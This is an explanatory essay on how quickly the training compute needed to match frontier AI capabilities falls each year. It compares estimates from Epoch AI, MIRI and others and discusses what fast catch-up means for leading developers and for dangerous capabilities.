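# The falling cost of matching frontier AI, and how long a lead can last

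## Reaching a capability first and reaching it later

AI developers reach the same abilities at different times, and those who get there later usually need fewer resources. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Several other companies had reasoning models within months. One of these models, DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came close to o1 on some tests. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations and makes a speculative guess of ten times that for o1.

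The leader is the developer that reaches a level of capability first, and followers are those that reach it later, often at a lower cost. The length of the delay and the difference in cost affect whether a company can earn back what it spends on research, and how long a dangerous ability stays with the few organisations that can afford to create it.

### How a language model is made

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Pre-training sets most of them. The network predicts each next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a very large body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the next predictions slightly better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this as training a predictor or,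 equivalently, a compressor, and regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence it produces.

Developers then post-train the model. They tune it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. The developer then fixes the parameters and runs the model for users, a stage called inference.

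Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, pre-training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Post-training adds to this, but companies publish little about how much.

With a given set of methods, more training compute makes a more capable model. Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. In an essay on software progress, Epoch AI calls the factor of this reduction the compute efficiency gain. Multiplying the gain by the training compute actually used gives the effective compute. If a new method has a gain of 3, a run of 10^25 FLOP is equivalent to one of 3 × 10^25 FLOP with the old method. A developer can use that gain to reach the old level with a third of the compute, or to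 reach a higher level with the same compute.

### Scores that stand for a capability level

Judging whether two developers reached the same level requires a common measure. One option is pre-training loss, which measures how badly the network predicts text, but Kaplan notes that companies rarely share it, and it doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. Most comparisons therefore use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by the share a model gets right.

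A single benchmark works only over a limited range. Weak models all score near zero on a hard one and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one, so it cannot separate them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. They suppose that

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, α a slope that belongs to the benchmark, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They then look for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 known scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never sat the same test can still be compared, through the other models and tests that connect them.

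On their scale, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, scores 2.65. On a benchmark with difficulty 1.60 and slope 1, GPT-4 should score 50% and GPT-5 about 74%. If the slope is 4, GPT-5 should score over 98%, which leaves little room to measure stronger models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI keeps up to date, uses the same method but rescales the numbers, so the leading models of mid-2026 score around 160.

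A single index score is convenient, but it assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues say that it cannot do so cleanly, and their prediction errors show where it fails. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. A follower can therefore match a leader's index score and still trail on the tasks that a particular user cares about. Developers can also tune a model towards well-known tests, which raises its score more than its usefulness.

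### Four costs that are easy to confuse

The final training run is the one that produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate its cost by dividing the run's total operations (FLOP) by the number one chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by the hourly rent. For the H800, a chip common in China, they use a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, of which pre-training achieves perhaps 15–35%, and a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. At 25% and $2, a run of R1's size takes 4.5 million chip-hours and costs $9 million. The ends of their ranges give roughly $5 million and $22 million, so the cost remains quite uncertain even when the FLOP count is well estimated.

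That run depends on a research programme in which developers test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. According to Denain and Wu, final runs accounted for 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. They find shares of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclosed the totals. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a higher share of computing operations, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

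FLOP counts leave out what companies spend on data, including expert-written answers, filtering, and the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI puts the data-related spending of OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars.

The final cost is that of running the finished model, which grows with the number of users and the length of the answers. It can be smaller than outsiders expect. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and less than a third of it went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). A model that reasons for longer before answering can score higher without a larger training run, so part of an apparent saving in training may reappear as a higher cost per answer.

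The most common mistake is to compare the cost of a follower's final training run with a leader's whole budget. Comparing a $9 million run with OpenAI's $5 billion budget makes the follower look more than 500 times as efficient, but this mostly compares one model with a year of research. When a follower does spend less on research, it is usually because someone else has already found out which ideas work. That saving is real, but it is separate from any reduction in the compute needed for the run itself.

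### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

The term "algorithmic progress" refers to two quantities. Catch-up progress is the factor by which the training compute needed to reach an already attained capability level falls each year. Frontier progress is the increase in the highest capability attainable with a given amount of compute, due to better algorithms and data. Under simple assumptions, the two are the same.

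Suppose a leader uses 10^25 FLOP to score 100 on some index, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points with this year's methods. A year later, a follower scores 100 with 10^24 FLOP, so catch-up progress is tenfold. If the full reduction in compute also applies at higher scores, the leader can now score 110 with 10^25 FLOP. That score would have taken 10^26 FLOP a year earlier, so frontier progress is also tenfold.

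But suppose that better algorithms account for only a factor of 3 of the follower's saving, and that the remaining factor of about 3.3 came from distillation, or training on the outputs of the leader's model. No model that scores 110 exists yet for the leader to distill, so only the factor of 3 helps, and it takes the leader to just under 105. Catch-up progress is still tenfold, while frontier progress is threefold. Epoch AI similarly argues that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation reduces the training compute needed to reach existing levels of effective compute but does not make higher levels reachable at that budget.

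However, some changes in method reduce compute by a larger factor in larger training runs. They therefore help a leader with a very large run more than a smaller follower's reduction in compute would suggest.

Researchers can observe catch-up progress because the models involved already exist. They take each model's release date, score and estimated training compute, then fit a line through the models that used the least compute to reach each level of capability. The compute estimates are often poor, and when a follower trained on another model's outputs, the usual accounting leaves out the compute that went into that other model. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed to match a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

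When a leader's new model beats its old one, it has usually had both better methods and more compute. Separating the two effects requires an estimate of what the old methods would have achieved with the new model's compute. Nobody trained GPT-4 again at ten times the size with the techniques of 2023, for example. Researchers can train small models the old way and extrapolate, or fit a statistical model to the systems that companies did release, but either way they have to assume how the old methods would have continued to improve with scale. The falling cost of matching existing capabilities is better measured, but a fast fall is only weak evidence about how fast new capabilities will arrive.

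### Looking back and looking forward

The gap between two developers can also be expressed in time, again in two ways. The follower lag is the time between the leader reaching a level and the follower's latest model matching it, which can be measured. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, so it can only be forecast.

The time since the leader passed the follower's present level equals the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level only if the follower covers that gap as fast as the leader did. Suppose a leader gains 20 points a year, a follower gains 10, and the follower is 10 points behind. The leader passed the follower's present level six months ago, but the follower needs another twelve months to reach the leader's present level. Using six months as the estimate of the follower's remaining time would therefore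 understate it by half.

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi-K3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated its ECI score at 155.5, between the scores of two OpenAI models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. The strongest American model at the time was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which scaling01 placed at about 161. If the trend for Chinese models as a group continued, they would reach that score in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview's release. Moonshot's own trend is steeper, and would reach it in December 2026, 8.6 months after the release.

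Part of the difference between five months and nine or eleven comes from the choice of starting date. Measured from the launch of Kimi-K3, the wait is a little over five months on Moonshot's trend, almost the same as the backward-looking figure, and just under eight months on the trend for Chinese models as a group. Both conventions are defensible, but a lag is hard to interpret unless its starting date is given.

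The scores are also uncertain. The 90% interval for Kimi-K3 runs from 153.9 to 158.2, and the figure for Mythos Preview is converted from Anthropic's own version of the index. Release dates add bias, since Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the public announcement. The measured lag also depends heavily on the index. scaling01 found that Kimi-K3 trailed by only about a month and a half on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives most of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems.

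### What cheap catch-up means for the leader

In its review of 2025, Epoch AI concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability, because frontier capabilities are likely to become widely available in less than a year. If so, a leader has only a short time to charge for being first, and its costs are growing. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's revenue still exceeded its compute costs in the second quarter of 2026, at $11.6 billion against $5.6 billion, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

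Falling costs do not necessarily weaken the leader's position, because the leader can apply most of the same savings to a larger budget. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Epoch AI points out that a tenfold gap stays tenfold when a new technique helps both sides equally. Savings narrow the gap only if they help followers more than leaders.

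If any fixed level of capability becomes cheap soon after someone reaches it, the leader's advantage may last as long as it keeps paying to move ahead, or it may shrink however much the leader spends, because followers inherit too much of each advance. Which of these is true matters less for a capability that is dangerous in itself. If a certain level is enough to help a novice make a biological weapon, the important date is when many people can afford that level, and the leader does not delay that date by moving further ahead.

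## How fast the training compute for a fixed capability falls

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites published estimates of catch-up progress that range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year. The difference is large because the rate compounds. Suppose a capability first takes a training run of 10^25 FLOP. If the requirement falls threefold a year, matching the capability three years later takes about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which costs roughly $800,000 in chip rental at the speed and price assumed above for R1. At tenfold a year the rental costs about $22,000, and at sixtyfold about $100.

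Researchers estimate the rate in two ways. Some use data on many models to fit an equation relating capability to compute and time, and they mostly find that the compute required falls by a factor of three to six per year. Others draw a line through the models that reached a given capability level with the least compute, which usually gives a factor of ten or more per year.

### Fitting an equation

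The standard historical figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and judged each by how well it predicted three standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law, an equation that links a model's loss to its size and training data:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. They then multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year. With better methods, a newer model performs as if it were larger and had seen more text than it really had, and the growth of those factors measures the improvement.

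*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* compared about 90 variants of a statistical model and found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3), which most writers round to three. The paper's conference version has a wider interval of 2 to 22 months, or a factor of roughly 1.5 to 64 a year. The estimate is best treated as historical, because its data stop in 2023 and it covers only pre-training, so it leaves out what reasoning training has added since.

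Ho and colleagues later replaced text prediction with the capability scores of their Rosetta Stone paper. For models that share the same methods, they suppose that

capability = k·log(compute) + b,

where the logarithm is natural, k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k they needed models that differed in size but not in method. Only three families had enough data, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's score. Subtracting k·log(compute) from any other model's score gives its b. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year.

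To turn this into a saving, suppose last year's methods reached some capability with compute F₁ and this year's reach it with F₂. Then

k·log(F₁) + b = k·log(F₂) + b + 0.297,

so log(F₁/F₂) = 0.297/0.168 ≈ 1.77, and F₁/F₂ = e^1.77 ≈ 5.9. The compute needed for the same capability falls about sixfold in a year.

The result depends heavily on k, which was estimated from twelve models. If extra compute raises capability by less, better methods must explain more of the observed gain. Keeping the yearly rise in b at 0.297 but using the k of Llama 3.1 alone, 0.12, would double the yearly saving to about twelvefold. The estimated rise in b also changes with k, and when this is included, the paper's figure is 20-fold using Llama 3.1 and 4-fold using Llama 2. Estimating k from every model with a known compute figure gives a saving of about 3-fold, while an ordinary regression on compute and release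 date gives 20-fold, with a 95% interval of 7 to 40. Estimates from the same capability scores therefore range from about 3-fold to 20-fold. Compute and methods improved together over these years, so the data do little to separate their effects.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied similar reasoning to the "time horizon" tracked by the evaluation organisation METR. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, 1% more training compute lengthened it by about 0.45%. At that rate, doubling every seven months requires effective compute to grow about fourteenfold a year. Training compute itself grew roughly fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 for better methods,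 with a 95% interval of 2 to 37.

This estimate includes gains from post-training, but its exchange rate comes from only two model families. One of them, Llama 3.1, also produced the figure of 20 on the Rosetta Stone scale, so the choice of capability measure matters a good deal too.

Other estimates are also close to threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists a halving time of nine months for image classification, or 2.5-fold a year. It also estimates that better algorithms cut the price of running open-weight models by a factor of 3.2 a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. These figures measure different things, and their central values agree more closely than their intervals would suggest.

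### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

Drawing lines needs less theory. With compute on a logarithmic scale, the slope of the line at each capability level gives the rate directly.

In an appendix, Ho and colleagues did this for ten overlapping bands of capability and found that the training compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10. They trusted these results less than those from the equation because each band contains so few models.

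Aaron Scher took the opposite view in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. He pointed out that the lines draw on more models than the twelve that determine k. He also objected that the main Rosetta Stone analysis leaves out distilled models. Followers can and do distill, so he counts the compute this saves as part of catching up. The exclusion seems to matter little here, since including distilled models moved the Rosetta Stone estimate only from about 6 to about 5.

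Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, at that time an average of ten benchmarks. His models date from March 2023 to September 2025. The lines at the different levels gave very different rates:

| Index score reached | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | 9× |
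| 25 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | 16× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | 6× |

The median of these rates is 16 times a year. Scher also averaged the slopes, weighting each level by how informative he judged it to be and giving the top three levels no weight. That average corresponds to 57 times a year, the source of the "60×" in the title. It depends heavily on the line at level 45, and without that level the same weights give about 25 times a year. The median is the safer summary because a single extreme line hardly changes it.

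Scher's overall estimate, which also draws on earlier studies, is that the compute needed falls 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's best guess of 10, mentioned earlier, comes from Anson Ho's 2026 review of much the same evidence. It is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training.

| Estimate | Data | Yearly fall | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
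| Ho and colleagues, Rosetta Stone | Scores from 38 benchmarks, models up to 2025 | 6× | 1–50× across model families |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizons, 2019–2025 | 3.5× | 2–37× (95%) |
| MIRI, lines | Artificial Analysis index, 2023–2025 | 16× median, 57× weighted mean | Single lines from 2× to 30,000× |
| MIRI, overall judgement | Lines and earlier studies | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Review of the literature, 2026 | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

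### Two Qwen models compared

Scher checked the trend against two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, pre-training took

6 × (72 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

Adding a tenth for post-training, probably a generous allowance, brings the total to 8.6 × 10^24.

Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months later. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3.3 billion of them for any one token, and only those count towards compute. It trained on about 36 trillion tokens, so the same calculation gives

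1.1 × 6 × (3.3 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

The newer model therefore used about 11 times less compute. An elevenfold saving in seven and a half months is equivalent to about 47-fold in a year. The same saving would take 7.1 months at Scher's weighted average of 57-fold a year, just over ten months at his median of 16-fold, and more than two years at threefold. The newer model, with its reasoning mode on, also scored higher than the older one, so the saving at exactly equal capability would be somewhat larger.

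Part of the improvement came from longer answers. The newer model generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, and the older one 8.5 million. Scher estimated that this cost roughly $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one. But the two base models, before post-training, performed about equally well on a different set of benchmarks. The saving in pre-training compute was therefore real, although reasoning explains much of the newer model's lead.

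This comparison covers only one pair of models, which Scher chose partly because both were close to the most compute-efficient of their time, so it shows only that such a rate is possible. Another pair suggests slower progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, released five years earlier, and did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI used the relation between compute and score in other GPT models to estimate that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

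### Outliers and uncertain compute figures

One unusual model can greatly change the slope of a line fitted to six points. Early critics of Scher's results objected that they depended heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people believe that both models used a great deal of compute to make up for weaker methods. If so, almost any competent successor would look far more efficient. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

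He had also run a leave-one-out test, which removes each model on a line in turn, finds the new set of models with the least training compute and fits the line again. At an index score of 15, the yearly fall stayed between 8-fold and 13-fold whichever model he removed, and at 30 it stayed between 14-fold and 26-fold. Other scores gave results that depended heavily on which model he removed. At 40, the rate ranged from 9 to almost 17,000, and at 10 it could drop to nearly 1. Several levels support a rate of around ten or more, but the test doesn't give a useful upper limit.

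Some of the fastest rates come from comparing models released close together. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Similarly, Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. If that drop repeated every month for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. But the drop mostly reflects a difference in efficiency between two companies at about the same time.

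Errors in the compute figures are harder to deal with because they don't cancel out. The line includes only the models that used the least compute to reach a given level, so a model whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated is likely to end up on it. A model whose compute is overestimated usually drops out, unless it was the first to reach its level. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a fall of about 200 times a year because of a couple of wrong entries in the database. He corrected the errors he found, and using only Epoch AI's most confident estimates, he still got a median of 13 times a year and a weighted average of 47.

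Missing models can bias the result in either direction. OpenAI's o1 has no reliable training compute figure, and it may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. If so, the line at that level should start lower and fall more slowly. If the data are missing a recent model that took very little compute to train, the line should fall faster.

### Benchmark tuning, post-training and longer answers

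If later models have been tuned more towards well-known tests, catch-up looks faster than it is. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing nine benchmarks on which leading developers report results with ten on which they don't. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported set, but the difference was not statistically significant. With their k, 0.12 units correspond to about a factor of two in compute. If the whole advantage had built up over the two and a half years of Scher's data, removing it would lower his median from 16 to about 12.

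That comparison can't rule out tuning that carries over to tests nobody reports, and it doesn't cover ordinary work outside benchmarks. Even without such tuning, the Artificial Analysis index may favour newer models because it included tasks in which a model uses software tools, and few developers trained for those in 2023. Scher replies that people care about the cost of matching a model on the tasks they need now. That focus is reasonable for a company choosing a model, but it makes the result a poorer measure of the cost to a follower of reproducing everything an older model could do.

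Post-training complicates these estimates in two ways. First, the 2024 estimate of threefold a year leaves out the gains from post-training. Epoch AI's review cites savings of 5 to 30 times from individual post-training techniques, and roughly tenfold from early reasoning training on science and mathematics tests. Second, Scher's scores include those gains, but his compute figures generally leave out the compute used for post-training. He believes this was less than a tenth of pre-training compute for most of his models, though Grok 4 is a known exception. Even if a follower's post-training had used as much compute as its pre-training, a sixteenfold saving would still be eightfold after counting both. The omission matters more for recent models because developers are putting more compute into reinforcement learning.

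A deeper disagreement concerns reasoning models, which shift some of the compute from training to use. Critics say the trend lines count this shift as a saving. Scher thinks it matters little for dangerous capabilities, where the cost per task is small. He cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, which would hardly deter an attacker. The shift matters more to a company running millions of tasks a day. The estimates of catch-up progress are therefore more informative about who can obtain a capability than about what it costs to use widely.

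### Developers with unequal methods

The 2024 equation assumes that the quality of methods depends only on the date, so all developers in a given year are treated as equally good. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how the estimate is biased when this is false. If developers with better methods also train on more data, some of the gains from their methods are attributed to the data, and progress is underestimated. If they instead use less data because they can compete without as much, progress is overestimated. In simulations where efficiency improved by 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

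Some evidence suggests that the 2024 estimate is too high. The exponent β, which measures how quickly loss falls with more data, is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so it could be nine times too fast. Because this is an exponential growth rate, correcting it by that much would shrink a threefold yearly saving to about 13% a year. Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, since the two results could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. The problem affects the Rosetta Stone estimate of 6 less, because its k comes from model families that share the same methods.

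A more direct solution is to measure the differences between developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) did this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, excluding reasoning models. It measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and used a regression to estimate each major developer's efficiency separately. Improvements shared across the field reduced the training compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last of the study's three periods. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the reduction was roughly a factor of 3.5 per year.

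The differences between developers were larger. The most efficient developer got about 61 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and even two models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of 40. Mertens and colleagues also tracked the least compute any major developer used to reach a modest score of 15%, adjusted for guessing. It fell 50-fold in at most a little over two years, or at least sixfold a year. Shared progress and company-specific methods contributed about equally to that fall. With small developers included, the fall was close to 8,000-fold.

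These results help explain why the lines give faster rates than the equations. A regression estimates how much the whole field has improved, while a line follows whichever developer is most efficient at the time. The lines are noisy, but they come closer to measuring catch-up progress. The evidence therefore points to a figure nearer tenfold than threefold for recent years. The sixtyfold figure depends too much on one capability level, and the threefold figure leaves out post-training and the advantage of the best followers. However, a typical follower without access to the best methods will save less than the lines suggest.

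### One rate for every scale and every task

The equations also assume that better methods cut compute by the same factor in small and large training runs. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), past improvements have mostly favoured large runs, so the standard equation is misspecified. Ho and colleagues recognise that better methods might change k as well as b, but they had too few models at different scales to test this. If the objection is right, the yearly rate depends on the size of the run, and a rate measured at around 10^25 FLOP would overstate how much compute the same new methods save a follower training at 10^22.

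The rate probably also differs between tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. It fits curves near the top of the range of scores on six benchmarks, using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of the six, curves fitted to earlier models still described later ones well. In mathematical reasoning, the score attainable with a given amount of compute kept rising.

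This is hard to reconcile with a tenfold yearly saving on every task, which should have lifted all the curves. The curves track a high percentile of models, so they could miss a few unusually efficient ones, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Mertens and colleagues also found faster progress in mathematics, where the shared saving was 11-fold, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro. An index that gives more weight to mathematics will tend to show faster catch-up.

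### A forecast for September 2026

Scher also predicted that by 29 September 2026, the least training compute used to reach a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis index would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. This is about a twentieth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was released on 29 September 2025 and scored 65.9 after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. A model that used 3 billion parameters per token and trained on 10.5 trillion tokens would use about the predicted amount. Scher's 80% interval was 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

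Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, considered Scher's method unreliable but made a similar central forecast of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a thirteenfold fall, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. He added that the fall in compute needed to reach a given benchmark score tends to overstate catch-up progress as he understands it, so he expected the underlying rate to be slower.

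Nobody seems to have published a result for either forecast since the date passed, and they are now awkward to score because Artificial Analysis has changed its index. Version 4.0 dropped MMLU-Pro and two sets of competition problems, one in mathematics and one in programming, and added harder tests, including some based on business work. The leading model at that point, GPT-5.2 at its extra-high reasoning setting, scored only 51, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. A score of 65 is therefore much harder to reach on the new scale than on the one the forecasters had in mind.

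A fair test would run the candidates on the original ten benchmarks. Another option is to find the model that used the least training compute to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where it scores 144 according to Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page. That would test a slightly different claim, since the two indexes weight tasks differently, and it would still depend on estimates of training compute. Either test might do little to show which forecaster was more accurate, because any fall between about fourfold and sixtyfold lies inside both of their intervals.

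## Where the compute savings come from

If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, it fell about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI doubts that better algorithms alone explain this, because the two models have broadly similar designs. It suggests that training data has also improved, and that some methods cut compute by a larger factor in larger training runs. How much each contributes matters to a developer with a small budget, which can use better data at any scale but may gain little from a method that helps only in very large runs.

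### Training old designs again

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with old and new methods and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss. They wanted to explain a 22,000-fold saving in compute between 2012 and 2023, a figure that comes from compounding the historical rate of nearly threefold a year.

The researchers first took a modern 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, and removed recent improvements one at a time. Each improvement had cut compute by less than fourfold, and most by far less. The savings also overlapped. Four changes should have cut compute 3.55-fold if their savings multiplied, but together they cut it only 1.33-fold. Even with estimates from other papers for methods the researchers could not test, the total savings at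 small scale stayed below 100-fold.

They then compared the Transformer with the design it replaced, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 11 million. To reach the same loss as the Transformer, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute at about 10^15 FLOP and 29 times as much at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. These ratios come from the paper's November 2026 revision. The first version had 6.3 and 26, which Epoch AI's essay uses.

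### How a steeper curve makes the saving grow

As compute C grows, a model's loss falls towards a floor. The part above the floor shrinks roughly in proportion to C^(−s), where s is about 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the Transformer's excess loss by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. For the LSTM to achieve the same 19% cut, it needs

10^(0.093/0.067) ≈ 24

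times the compute. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute thus widens the gap by a factor of about 2.4. Starting from 7.9 at 10^15 FLOP, the gap is about 19 at 10^16, 47 at 10^17 and 4,000 at 10^22. Nobody has to invent anything along the way. In the Rosetta Stone equation of Ho and colleagues, this kind of progress would be a rise in k.

A second change also saved more compute in larger training runs. In 2020, Kaplan and co-workers recommended using most additional compute for larger models, with training data growing more slowly. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. The two rules perform about equally well in runs of around 10^20 FLOP, but at 10^23 FLOP the newer one reduces the compute needed nearly tenfold.

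In the first version of the paper, all the changes together cut the compute needed 21,400-fold at about 10^23 FLOP. Moving from the LSTM to the Transformer accounted for a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla correction for almost 10, which leaves about 2.5 for everything else. The revision estimates a total saving of 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for the compute of leading runs in 2023, and attributes 88% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the same two changes. In both versions, the saving depends heavily on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that at a constant 10^18 FLOP, the 21,400-fold saving would have been only 155-fold.

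These totals depend on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the revised total applies to runs more than 100,000 times larger, and the original total to runs about a million times larger. Small errors in the slopes grow over that range. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.075 instead of 0.067, the calculation above would give a gap of under 400 at 10^22 FLOP, a tenth as large. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might improve the LSTM's scaling, since researchers have put far more work into scaling Transformers. The experiments are good evidence that the gap widens with scale but weak evidence for its size in a large run.

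The comparison with LSTMs also does little to explain recent catch-up. Leaders and followers have both used Transformers for years, so the switch from LSTMs cannot be how a follower in 2025 matched a 2024 Transformer with less compute. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If such models have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers, a series of ever larger ones improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

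The twofold figure may be too low. Forethought cites later studies that estimate a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and a 20-fold gain at 10^20, and within each study the gain grows with compute. The estimates differ widely, but they suggest that at least one newer method also helps large runs more.

### Compute-dependent and compute-independent innovations

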